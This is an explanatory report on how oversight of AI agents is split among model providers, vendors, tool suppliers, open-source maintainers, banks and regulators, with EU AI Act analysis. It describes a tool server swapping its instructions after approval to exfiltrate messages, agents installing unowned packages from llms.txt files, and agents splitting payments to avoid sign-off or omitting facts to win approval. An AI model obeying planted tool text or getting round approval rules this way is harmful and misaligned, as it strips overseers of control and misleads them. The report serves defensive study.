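# Distributed oversight of AI agents that use third-party tools, open-source components and cloud services

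## What does an AI agent depend on, and who controls each part?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps towards a goal, acts through software tools, observes the results and repeats. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers' questions and process documents. Unlike a chatbot that only displays answers, an agent can change files, send emails or make payments. Typically one company trains the model, another writes the program around it, and several more supply the tools, software packages and computers. Overseeing an agent requires the ability to see what it does, change how it works, stop it and fix its mistakes, and usually no single company in the chain can do all four.

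### The loop and the software around it

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The model plans. A program called the harness turns the model's output into actions, feeds the outcomes back as new input and can pause for a person's approval. The scaffold is additional software that gives the model tools, memory and access to services. Under the report's definition, a system without this loop of action and feedback is not an agent, however capable its model.

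A language model only produces text. If that text contains an instruction to look up purchase order 1182, the harness has to pick out the instruction, run the search and add the answer to the model's next input. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of scientists testing agents in a computational biology laboratory, divides an agent more coarsely, into the model and an "action layer" that carries out the plan. Checking an agent then means checking both whether the action ran without error and whether it was the right action, since a payment can go through without error to the wrong account.

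An agent depends on more than its harness. A tool is any outside function or service the agent can call, such as a search, a database or a payment, and a tool server is a program that offers tools to agents. Components are the software inside the agent or its tools, including open-source packages (code that anyone may use and copy) and the other packages those require. Developers download these from registries, which are public or private stores of packages, models or tool servers. Some agents also load packages while running, as the trade publication TechInformed noted in its account of official security guidance, so a list of components made on launch day may soon be out of date. The agent and its software usually run on computers rented from a cloud host. To use each outside service, the agent also needs an access token, a digital credential that grants it stated permissions.

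### One tool call under MCP

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common connection standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes it as the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. Anthropic says the products that have adopted it include ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. The protocol's maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main developer kits when they released the current version on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

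A tool call involves three kinds of program: a host, a client and a tool server. The host is the application that runs the agent. It creates a separate client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server.

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns a list with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it expects.
2. The host places the list in the model's input. The model's output names a tool and fills in the inputs.
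3. The host may show the request to a person, who can refuse it.
4. The client sends the request to the server. Since the July release there is no opening handshake and no session, so each request carries all the protocol details the server needs. The tool's name also travels in a header, where a gateway (a checkpoint on the network) can read it and turn the request away.
5. The server does the work and returns a result. It may instead return an error, which the model can use to try again, or a request for missing information, in which case the client repeats the call with the answer attached.
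6. The client hands the result to the host, which adds it to the model's input, and the loop goes round again.

Developers can leave out the third step, confirmation by a person, and still comply with the Model Context Protocol. *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, says there "should" always be a person able to deny a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a strong recommendation and "must" an obligation. Clients must, however, treat a server's own notes on how its tools behave as untrusted unless the server itself is trusted.

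Approval can also become outdated. When a server's list of tools changes, the server should notify any client that has subscribed to such notices. But if the owner rewrites a tool's code and keeps its name and description, the list stays the same and no notice is sent. In guidance from May 2026, the NSA warns that the owner of an already trusted server can often change its abilities, or the data it reaches, without fresh approval. The guidance describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server presented a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it with a harmful one after its second use, and the agent then disclosed the user's messages. The July release has since tightened the rules on credentials, but it does not prevent a tool from changing after approval.

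What a tool server's owner can see also depends on the host. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out the principle that a server should receive only the information it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. But the NSA warns that some clients share messages freely among several servers. The developers of each host therefore determine how closely it follows the principle.

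### An agent that pays invoices

In an invented example, a furniture maker uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The furniture maker is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own work. The system provider is the vendor that built the agent around a language model and supplies it. The model provider trained that model and offers it to others. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses the same three roles, which come from European Union law, to trace who owes which duties.

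Five more parties are involved. A cloud host rents out the machines that run the agent and the firm's accounting ledger. A small company operates a hosted tool that reads documents. A volunteer maintains the open-source connector between the agent and the ledger, which the vendor downloaded from a public registry and built in. A bank holds the firm's account, and a card service issues the card number that the agent uses for small charges.

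A timber merchant emails a bill for £4,260, of which £4,200 is for oak, payable by bank transfer, and £60 is for delivery, payable by card. The vendor's harness picks up the email and sends the model provider the firm's instructions, the text of the email and the list of tools. The model's first output calls the document reader. The bill goes to the servers of the company that runs the reader, which return the supplier, amounts, due date and account number as separate fields. The model's next output calls the connector, which uses the firm's access token to find the matching purchase order in the ledger. The figures agree. The firm requires a manager's approval only above £5,000, so nobody at the firm looks at the bill. The agent sends the transfer order to the bank and the delivery charge to the card service, and the connector marks the invoice as paid.

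Nothing went wrong, but if something had, each party could have done roughly what the table shows. The entries are based on ordinary assumptions about such services, and some will differ under real contracts and settings.

| Party | See | Change | Stop | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm (deployer) | The bill, its ledger, its bank and card statements, and whatever log the vendor provides | Instructions, approval limit, the agent's permissions | Switch the agent off; cancel its access tokens | Correct its own ledger; ask others to return money |
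| Agent's vendor (system provider) | The model's inputs and outputs, tool calls and results, if it keeps them | The harness, the choice of tools, the version of the connector | Halt the agent for one customer or for all | Restore an earlier version of the agent; no power over money already sent |
| Model provider | The text that reaches the model and the text it returns | The model and its safeguards | Cut off access to the model | Restore an earlier model; nothing outside its own service |
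| Cloud host | Machines, accounts and traffic; normally not the meaning of the data | The computing service | Suspend the vendor's or the firm's account | Restore stored data, if the customer paid for backups |
| Document-reading company | The bill and the request that came with it | Its code, its tool description and the fields it returns | Refuse requests or shut the service | Issue a corrected reading; no power over what followed from the first |
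| Volunteer | The public code and any bug reports; no running copy | The next release of the connector | Withdraw a release, where the registry permits it; installed copies keep running | Publish a repaired release; no access to anyone's ledger |
| Bank | Payer, payee, amount and time; not the bill or the model's output | Its own payment checks and limits | Hold or refuse a transfer; block the agent's access | Ask the receiving bank to send the money back |
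| Card service | Merchant, amount and time | Spending limits on the card | Decline a charge; freeze the card | Refund a charge where the card scheme's dispute rules allow |

Suppose a new release of the connector replaces the timber merchant's account number with a wrong one, and the £4,200 goes to a stranger. The volunteer can fix the code but can't see the firm's ledger, and may never learn that the firm exists. The vendor can return to the older release once someone traces the fault to the connector. The bank could have held the transfer, but it saw only a plausible payee and a modest sum. The firm will probably find out first, when the merchant calls to ask for its money.

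None of them can simply undo the transfer. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-boundary irreversibility". Once an agent has committed its organisation to something external, reversing the commitment depends on the other party's cooperation, a contractual dispute or the courts, all of which are far slower than the agent.

The table also understates what a minor supplier can do when the firm is careless with permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a very similar hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker breaks into a low-risk tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, alters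 contracts and approves payments. None of this requires unusual skill, and the logs look normal because each action happens under the agent's own identity. In the same way, an attacker who broke into the document reader could gain control over the furniture maker's money that the reader's owners never had.

Knowledge of the system is as scattered as power over it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the model provider generally has the deepest technical expertise, while the vendor and the deployer know the setting. The provider cannot fully foresee risks that arise only once somebody combines the model with particular tools. Passi and Singh argue that a chance to intervene is of little use to people unless they understand the system, can see its actions and can control its behaviour. They conclude that builders and deployers should share oversight. That is sensible, but in the invoice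 example it leaves out the bank, the card service and probably the volunteer, each of whom holds a power that the firm and its vendor lack.

### Central and distributed arrangements

In centralised governance, one organisation sets, enforces and monitors the rules for the whole system. The vendor could attempt this here by writing all the rules, sending every tool call through its own gateway and keeping the only full record, but it still could not recall the transfer. In distributed oversight, several organisations each enforce, monitor and respond at the part they control, under agreed duties. A bank that already screens payments for its own reasons takes part in distributed oversight only once it and the firm have agreed what it will do, such as hold any first payment to a new account and telephone an agreed contact when it does.

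An enforcement point is a place in the chain where someone can allow, limit or refuse an action, such as the firm's £5,000 rule or the bank's payment check. A trace is a linked record of the steps in one task across all the systems involved. The timber bill left records with as many as seven organisations, which form a trace only if someone can link them.

A control line is the path by which a warning or an order to stop reaches someone who is both able and authorised to act on it. Sometimes the ability and the authority belong to different people. An engineer on the vendor's night shift, for example, may be able to switch the agent off with one command but lack the authority to halt a customer's payments, while the firm's finance director, who has that authority, is asleep. Escalation means passing a warning to people with the authority to decide what to do. Remediation means stopping an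 incident, removing its cause and repairing its effects. If a connector is faulty, the firm might stop the incident, the volunteer remove its cause and the bank repair its effects.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

- **Singular governance.** One organisation governs every agent in the system and can apply controls across the whole of it. It trusts the agents because it knows where they came from.
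- **Federated governance.** Several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under common rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a mediator such as an online marketplace. Each governs its own agents, and trust between them runs through the shared framework.
- **Open environments.** Agents meet with no central authority over them. Distrust is the starting point, and common rules exist only where participants adopt them voluntarily.

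With each tier, the deploying organisation loses more of the useful controls. The scheme deliberately covers only agents that interact with other agents, and treats the failures of a single agent as background. Where a vendor runs the agent or the model, a footnote counts the vendor and its customer as jointly deploying one agent. On that reading, the furniture maker's system involves eight parties but only one agent, so it appears to belong in the singular tier, the simplest of the three. That may be reasonable for a study of how agents affect each other, but it hides most of the difficulty with tools and components.

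The tiers are more helpful when applied to each connection separately. Reid and colleagues observe that the governance available depends on which boundary a link crosses. An organisation fully controls its internal links, contracts or platform terms can govern a link to another organisation, and a link to an agent on the open web may have no governance. The invoice agent's connections don't all fit one tier. The firm controls its own approval limit. The bank, the card service and the vendor have contracts with the firm, but these are mostly separate two-sided deals, without the common framework that defines the federated tier. The document-reading company may have a contract only with the vendor. The connector depends on an open-source licence and a volunteer's goodwill, which puts it close to the open tier.

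One of the report's risk factors, "cross-organisational opacity", applies almost unchanged to an agent's dependencies. Each organisation keeps its own logs, identity checks and monitoring, and these are not connected by default, whether the agent is dealing with a bank, a document reader or another company's agent. The report's long discussion of collusion between pricing agents and deceptive bargaining applies badly to dependencies such as software packages, which do not bargain. Those risks require an agent on the other side that acts for someone with their own interests.

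A deployment can also change tier without any decision by the firm. If the timber merchant starts using an agent to send its bills and answer queries about them, the system now includes a second agent, which the furniture maker does not govern. Reid and colleagues caution that organisations may wrongly go on treating such a system as singular. For now, one agent with many suppliers seems to be more common. In industry consultations in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connect several agents by design.

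## Why can no single organisation govern the whole chain?

Eight parties were involved in paying the timber bill, and each could stop or change only its own part. One reason is that a firm cannot give orders inside a company it does not own. Even generous contracts would not remove the other difficulties. Suppliers change their software after the firm has approved it, and rules that work separately can fail in combination. The people who would have to recognise a problem also work for different organisations and know different things.

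### Reach

An organisation that governs a whole system has what Reid and colleagues call "unilateral reach", and it loses that reach once other organisations' agents take part. A firm likewise lacks reach over a tool that another organisation runs. The furniture maker can lower its own approval limit in a minute, but if it wants the document reader to reject bills with a smudged account number, it has to ask its vendor to ask the company that runs the reader.

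The firm also can't look inside the service. In *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, the research and advisory firm Forrester says that a company buying an agent from a supplier does not control its code, prompts, tests or reasoning design. The buyer receives "a capability boundary and a set of claims about behavior", with no evidence of how the supplier produces that behaviour. Forrester offers no figures, but the description fits most hosted software. A large customer may be able to negotiate audits or see test results, but a furniture maker probably can't.

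Automated scanners are meant to get round this by rating tool servers from outside, but their ratings can differ widely. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a July 2026 study, *Rethinking MCP Security*, that collected 64,611 tool servers and got more than 37,000 of them running well enough to test in operation. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, and the researchers judged those ratings unreliable. Schipper runs a separate scanner on the same ecosystem, which puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. Schipper considers both figures honest. Most of what a scanner reports is a rule of thumb, and the report almost never states that nobody has read the source code. A deployer that relied on such ratings could reject nearly every server or accept most of them, depending on which scanner it used.

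A deployer's lack of control over its suppliers' services matters in ordinary breakdowns as well as in attacks. Varun Dubey runs a web agency that handles its publishing, customer support and sales records through tool servers connected to a coding agent. Dubey's *MCP Servers Change Under You* (2026) lists six incidents, including an expired sign-in, missing tools, failed connections and wrong results. Dubey warns that when a server changes or stops connecting, the agent may carry on as if nothing had happened. This is one agency's experience, but most deployers will probably meet faults like these more often than attacks. Dubey recommends pinning versions, testing the servers and monitoring them. A customer can do all of this from outside, but none of it repairs the supplier's service.

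### Change after approval

An approval covers a tool as it was when somebody reviewed it. The WhatsApp demonstration showed how a tool's owner can change it later. The packages the tool depends on can also change, sometimes without the owner doing anything.

The most detailed measurements concern those nested packages. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes tests that James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, reported from its lab in November. AI coding assistants on an administrator's workstation used several tool servers. In one week, these servers made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Harmful code in any of the servers' packages would have run with the same access.

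Each server was "pinned", meaning its configuration named one exact version to run. Over five weeks, one server ran with 15 different sets of packages, even though nobody changed the configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP developer kit.

The pin fixed only the top-level package. The assistants started their servers with a launcher, a program that downloads a package and runs it. For one community-made server, the launcher used the package's general list of requirements instead of the project's lock file, which records the exact version and a content fingerprint for every nested package. So whenever the launcher rebuilt the server's environment, it selected roughly 60 packages afresh from the public Python registry.

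Most launches reused a stored copy. But for one server that an assistant started 162 times in a week, the store held 19 builds of the same release, about one for every two days. An attacker's package may stay in a registry for only minutes or hours, so each rebuild is another chance to include one. Zorz reports no malicious package among those that changed, and the tests are best read as measuring exposure to such packages.

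Corelight also reviewed 35 tool servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch nested packages from a public registry at every launch, or at every installation or build. The 35 were not a random sample, so the share among all servers could be quite different. Lagermann says every administrator he has spoken to used at least one server with this weakness, but Zorz does not say how many he spoke to.

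A deployer can stop this drift. Corelight froze five servers by fixing each to one exact state of its source code, installing it once from a lock file, launching it directly and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and each server's packages still matched the list from installation day.

A deployer that freezes a server's packages takes over maintenance that somebody else used to do. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those were relevant to security. The servers that Lagermann maintains are checked for known weaknesses every night and updated the next morning if one is found. Few small firms could keep up this work. Changing the recommended installation would help every user, but only maintainers and distributors can do it. Lagermann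 notified those responsible for the 23 servers. As a result, one company that hosts an exchange for agents has changed its security reviews, and one vendor is repackaging its server.

Attackers published harmful versions of 18 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* identifies these packages as indirect requirements of the official MCP developer kit for TypeScript, so a developer who used only the official kit could still have been exposed. A package can also turn harmful after a clean history, as the tool-server package postmark-mcp did. The security firm Bishop Fox cites this case and recommends that organisations keep an internal registry and review each new version before adopting it.

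An agent may also fetch code that nobody at the firm has reviewed. Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) describes research on this problem by an Israeli startup, which Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies as Pandex. The researchers studied llms.txt files, which companies put on their websites to give AI agents a short description of a product and, often, instructions for installing it. Some of the instructions named packages or web domains that nobody owned, so anyone could have claimed them.

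The published totals differ. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Schneier (2026) quotes an extract that gives 8,265 files on 6,214 live domains, with unregistered names in 120 files, each on a different site. Tom's Hardware gives 8,565 files and 237 references, while Ars Technica counted 227 install commands. One file can contain several references, which explains part of the gap but not the different file totals.

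To find out whether agents followed such instructions, the researchers registered some of the names and published harmless packages that only reported back when they ran. According to *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026), the first report came from inside a Fortune 500 company in under four minutes, and one from a second such company came within the hour. A few dozen more followed. Records of which programs had started each installation showed that coding agents were involved, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. The researchers also tested five configurations of leading models. In some trials, an agent given only a vendor's name found the documentation unaided and installed an unregistered package. None of the accounts gives the number of agents that read such a file and installed nothing, so the finding shows that this happens inside large companies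 but not how often.

In at least one case, involving the sign-in service Clerk, a company's documentation could lead an agent to a package name that the company had not registered. Someone else had registered it and uploaded code that sent out information about the machine. Clerk corrected the documentation after it learned of the problem.

In remarks that readers quote beneath Schneier's post, Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, explains that an instruction can be harmless when a company writes it but become dangerous once the package or domain lapses and someone else claims it. In such cases, the change comes after approval. Other references were probably wrong from the start. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists human error, copying mistakes and AI-invented documentation among the possible reasons. It also names two remedies, which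 depend on different parties. Companies can clean up their documentation, and agents can stop treating documentation as commands to carry out, though the article considers the second unlikely to happen soon. A deployer can't apply either remedy across the whole chain, but it can restrict what its own agents may install.

### Combination

Even if no supplier changes its software and every check works, the whole system can still break a rule that each part complies with.

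Another invented firm requires a manager's sign-off for any invoice above €10,000. Its agent can pay through a bank or a card service, and each refuses any single payment above €10,000. When a supplier sends an invoice for €16,000, the agent submits the full amount to the bank, which refuses it. The model receives the refusal as an error and outputs a new plan to pay €8,000 through the bank and €8,000 through the card service. Both payments succeed without a manager having seen the invoice.

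| Check | Amount compared | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's cap on one payment | €8,000 | €10,000 | Passes |
| Card service's cap on one payment | €8,000 | €10,000 | Passes |
| Firm's rule, if its software checks each payment | €8,000, twice | €10,000 | Passes |
| Firm's rule as the firm meant it, per invoice | €16,000 | €10,000 | Needs sign-off |

The agent could pay an invoice of up to €20,000 without triggering any of the first three checks by making one payment through each of two services. Lower caps would not solve the problem, because with a limit of €5,000 per payment, the agent could pay the same invoice in four payments instead of two. The bank could add up the transfers it handles, but it does not see the card charge, and neither service has the information to link the two payments to one bill. The caps are also meant to limit what a thief or a faulty program can take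 at once, while the sign-off rule is meant to make a person think about large purchases.

The example adapts one from Forrester, in which an agent with a $1,000 cap splits a $5,000 payment into five transfers. Forrester describes similar failures with data and messages. A support agent allowed to open individual customer records opens 200 of them and compiles a database that no single employee may export. Five agents, each selling a different product line, contact the same customer on a day when company policy allows only one contact. Forrester presents these as tests for buyers to run on their own systems and does not report how often such failures occur.

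All of Forrester's cases could arise inside one company, so combination failures do not require several organisations. Splitting the chain between firms makes these failures harder to notice, because each firm's records then hold only half of the evidence.

Forrester describes one technical safeguard for payments, which ties each payment to its invoice number and allows only one payment per invoice. The software can enforce this without knowing the model's plan. But the rule would have blocked the furniture maker's legitimate timber bill, which called for £4,200 by transfer and £60 by card. A running total for each invoice works better. In the €16,000 case, the first payment would bring the total to €8,000 and go through, and the second would bring it to €16,000 and wait for a manager. Even that fails if the supplier sends two invoices of €8,000 for one order. Someone at the firm would have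 to anticipate this and set a total per order or per supplier.

### Knowledge and the many-hands problem

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described an older form of this difficulty, the "many-hands problem", in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people and companies contribute to a computer system, she argued, it becomes hard to find anyone who both made the decisive choice and could have foreseen the harm. One of her main examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor handling of early complaints all contributed. Nissenbaum wanted clearer standards of care and stricter liability for producers because confusion about who is responsible makes it easy for everyone to avoid responsibility.

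Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen the existing information gaps along the chain, and that requiring providers to disclose what they know does not adequately address fragmented responsibility. A provider cannot disclose a risk that appears only after someone else connects a new tool.

Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's offices, where it lost money. A second version, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better there. But at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Anthropic presumably knew more about the model than anyone else did, yet the results in its own offices were a poor guide to what would happen among another organisation's staff. One experiment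 proves little in general, but it is a reason to be cautious about leaving all the oversight to the party with the most technical knowledge.

Even inside one organisation, people who oversee different parts of a system may fail to connect what they know. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) reports interviews with six German officials, one from each of three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. The researchers recruited all six through a certificate course on public-sector AI that Schmitz coordinated.

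The officials described separate units for data protection, cyber security and accessibility, often outside the teams that build and run digital services. These units had considerable authority, including the power to veto projects. Project teams consulted them at specific points, such as when starting a project, using a new kind of data or adding a feature, and oversight generally ended after approval. Several of these relationships had turned adversarial, and some officials reported that teams cut back their plans before showing them to compliance staff. Only one interviewee knew of an AI-specific governance body with formal authority in their organisation. Officials who had worked in teams where governance staff took part in project management reported smoother approval and more successful projects.

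Schmitz and colleagues conclude that separate teams and occasional approvals probably cannot provide continuous oversight of agents. An agent generates too many events to send every one back to a central unit, so the departments that use agents must take on much of the work. But staff who oversee an agent while also relying on it may let it shape their judgement, so "some degree of central oversight" must likely remain. The researchers favour central coordination with duties spread throughout the organisation.

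Six interviews from one country, with people who had all chosen to take the same course, cannot establish how public bodies generally behave. The interviews also covered existing oversight of digital projects, so the conclusions about agents are partly a projection. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their study treats agencies as standalone bodies and leaves out their private suppliers. The findings are therefore at most suggestive for a chain of several companies. Still, coordination is already difficult between departments of one agency, and it would be surprising if it were easier between a furniture maker, its vendor and a volunteer who knows neither company.

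### Could one checkpoint do the job?

A sceptic could accept all four causes and still deny that the work has to be shared. On this view, the deployer doesn't need authority inside other firms, because an agent affects the outside world only through its calls, and the deployer can control those. It could give all the access tokens to a single checkpoint at its own boundary, so that the agent could not reach a bank, a tool or a registry any other way. The checkpoint would compare each tool's description with the approved copy, hold large payments for a manager to review and keep one record of everything. No supplier would have to agree to anything, and it would be clear who had been in charge when something went wrong.

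This is a serious proposal, and vendors already sell parts of it. Forrester describes products that approve, review or block each use of a tool at the point of connection. It considers them effective where the damage requires a specific action that they can block.

The argument is strongest for the split invoice. Both payments start from the same firm, so a checkpoint that kept a running total for each invoice would hold the second €8,000 for a manager. It would have to record earlier calls and match each one to its invoice, because checking each call separately would let both payments through. The total would also miss payments made outside the checkpoint, such as one that an employee makes by hand. Some combinations are much harder to express as a sum. In another of Forrester's tests, an agent asks a procurement manager to approve a supplier. It mentions the low price, quick delivery and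 existing relationship, but leaves out pending litigation and a failed quality audit. The manager approves, and the approval step has worked as designed. To catch the failure, the checkpoint would have to identify the missing facts.

Checkpoints have mixed results against tools that change after approval. A checkpoint can detect a new description, a different input field or a missing tool. It can prevent much of the drift that Corelight found, but only if it covers software downloads as well as tool calls, because the launcher fetched those packages before the server answered any call. An internal registry like the one Bishop Fox recommends would cover those downloads, and it would probably also have stopped agents from installing the unowned packages. A deployer with enough staff can therefore do most of this oversight itself for programs on its own machines.

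If the owner of a hosted tool rewrites it without changing its name or description, the deployer can send it a sample bill with known contents and check whether it returns the right answer. This test would catch a document reader that had begun to misread account numbers, but not one that read every bill correctly and also sent a copy to somebody else.

The checkpoint lets the deployer stop using other firms' services, but gives it no other real power over them. The deployer can't repair the document reader, inspect the bank's systems or recall a transfer, and refusing every doubtful call soon becomes expensive for a business that has to pay its suppliers. The furniture maker also doesn't run its own agent. The vendor's harness does the work on rented machines, so the calls to the model and the document reader never cross the furniture maker's network. The vendor would have to operate the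 checkpoint or agree to send its traffic through one that the customer controls. If the vendor operates it, the furniture maker is again relying on someone else's service, and the vendor is poorly placed to judge whether £4,200 is a reasonable price for oak.

Of these causes, a checkpoint does least about missing knowledge. It can record that the agent paid a new account number, but other organisations may hold all the facts that would make this alarming. The volunteer may already know that the latest connector is faulty, and the bank may have had complaints about the same account from other customers. Until one of them tells the firm, the checkpoint keeps applying its existing rules. Once the firm knows, the checkpoint is probably the quickest place to act, so it is worth having even if it cannot govern the chain alone. Forrester reaches a similar view from the buyer's side. It compared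 six approaches and found that no vendor offers end-to-end governance of agents, and it advises companies to combine controls on credentials with controls on plans or behaviour.

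## Who is legally answerable for a tool, a component or a cloud service?

A checkpoint gives a firm no right to inspect a supplier's service or have it repaired. Law can provide such rights, either by placing duties on the supplier directly or by making it sign a contract that contains them. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules of this kind, with duties for companies that train models and for those that build or use agents. A company that only supplies a tool has specific duties under the Act if the agent counts as high-risk, but those duties don't start until December 2027. Laws on software security, defective products and banking apply to some of the same suppliers sooner, but for narrower purposes.

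The furniture maker pays in pounds, so British law would govern most of its case. From here on, the example places the firm in Dublin to show what EU law adds. The timber bill is now €4,200 for oak and €60 for delivery.

### Model providers, system providers and deployers

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Providers must document their models and give those companies the information they need to use them properly. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026, according to its guidelines for model providers. Providers of open-source models can skip some of the documentation. But as the accountancy firm BDO explains in *Navigating the AI Act*, this exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale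 dangers of the most capable models.

Providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this. Gardhouse and colleagues note that, under the code, providers should test a model on single requests and also as part of an agent that uses tools and takes a series of actions. Testing the model as part of an agent is more realistic, but the provider still chooses the tools.

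Most of the Act's duties for system providers and deployers depend on whether the system is high-risk. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from the privacy association IAPP, summarises this category as AI used in product safety or in eight listed areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, make it accurate and secure, build in automatic logging, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. The deployer must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and warn the provider of serious problems.

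Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the furniture maker's agent is probably not high-risk, and far fewer of the Act's duties apply to it. The vendor and the firm must both take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) softened this duty when it amended the Act in July. The vendor must also tell the authorities if it has reason to believe that the agent endangers health, safety or fundamental rights (Schnurr, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, 2026). Losing a customer's money would not normally count as such a danger.

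An agent can become high-risk through a change of use. If the furniture maker started using its invoice agent to rank job applicants, it would legally become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other material, including its advertising, suggests that those uses are feasible.

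### The tool supplier's place in Article 25

The Act deals with suppliers in Article 25. In the European Commission's *Article 25*, an online edition that includes the 2026 amendments, the article covers any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to meet its own obligations.

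In principle, this duty covers nearly every supplier in an agent's chain, including the cloud host and the supplier of the document reader. But suppliers owe this help only to the system provider. A deployer that wants to know why a tool failed has to ask its vendor, whose agreement may not cover the question.

The duty also depends on the two sides knowing each other. An agent may call a search engine or weather service that the agent's provider has never contacted, and the service's owner may not know that the caller is a high-risk system. Schnurr concludes that a written agreement "appears infeasible" for connections that arise only while the system is running. Being free to use doesn't qualify these services for the open-source exemption, which requires an open-source licence. The wording therefore seems to require a written agreement even where, in practice, nobody will sign one.

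The exemption covers anyone who offers tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose models, to the public under a free and open-source licence. The volunteer who maintains the ledger connector would therefore owe the vendor nothing, even if the agent were high-risk. The European Commission's *Recital 89*, part of the preamble to the Act, only encourages such developers to publish documentation. This is fair to volunteers, who might otherwise stop sharing their code, but the vendor must find out for itself whether a component is safe.

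Schnurr proposes dealing with unknown suppliers through existing contracts, with each company collecting information from its direct suppliers and passing it on. Suppose 20 providers of high-risk systems all build on one agent platform, which relies on 14 models and data services. If each provider had to sign with the platform and with every one of the platform's suppliers, they would need 300 agreements. Passing information along the chain would take 34, with 20 between the providers and the platform and 14 between the platform and its suppliers. The disadvantage is that a warning then has to go through the platform, and Article 25 mostly does not specify what companies further up the chain owe one another.

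Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. A supplier that knew of such a use and accepted it could not rely on those terms. This would make the law workable, but the duty would not cover tools that agents find and call for themselves. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the conclusions, but large suppliers would benefit from the narrower reading.

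The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, may publish free, voluntary model terms for these agreements. Schnurr suggests they should specify which information a supplier publishes to everyone, which it gives to one customer in confidence, and which goes only to a regulator or a trusted outside checker. They should also separate what the supplier must send unasked, such as notice of an update, from what it provides on request. For an agent's tools, notice of updates is probably more valuable than information provided on request, because a customer can't ask about a change it hasn't noticed.

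Article 25 also requires the original provider of an ordinary system to cooperate with anyone who turns it into a high-risk one and so becomes its new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways of failing, and giving access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk. If the invoice agent's vendor had put that in its terms, it would not have to help the furniture maker with its use of the agent on job applicants.

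The same amendments allow fines for breaches of these cooperation duties, but the wording refers to "providers and operators". The Act defines an operator as a provider, deployer, product manufacturer, importer, distributor or authorised representative. A company that supplies only a conventional software tool is none of these. On a literal reading, an authority could fine the system's provider for a missing agreement but not the tool supplier that refused to sign it. But a document reader that uses machine learning might count as an AI system, which would make its owner a provider.

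### What applies in December 2026

None of Article 25 applies yet. The amending law moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lawmakers explained that they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

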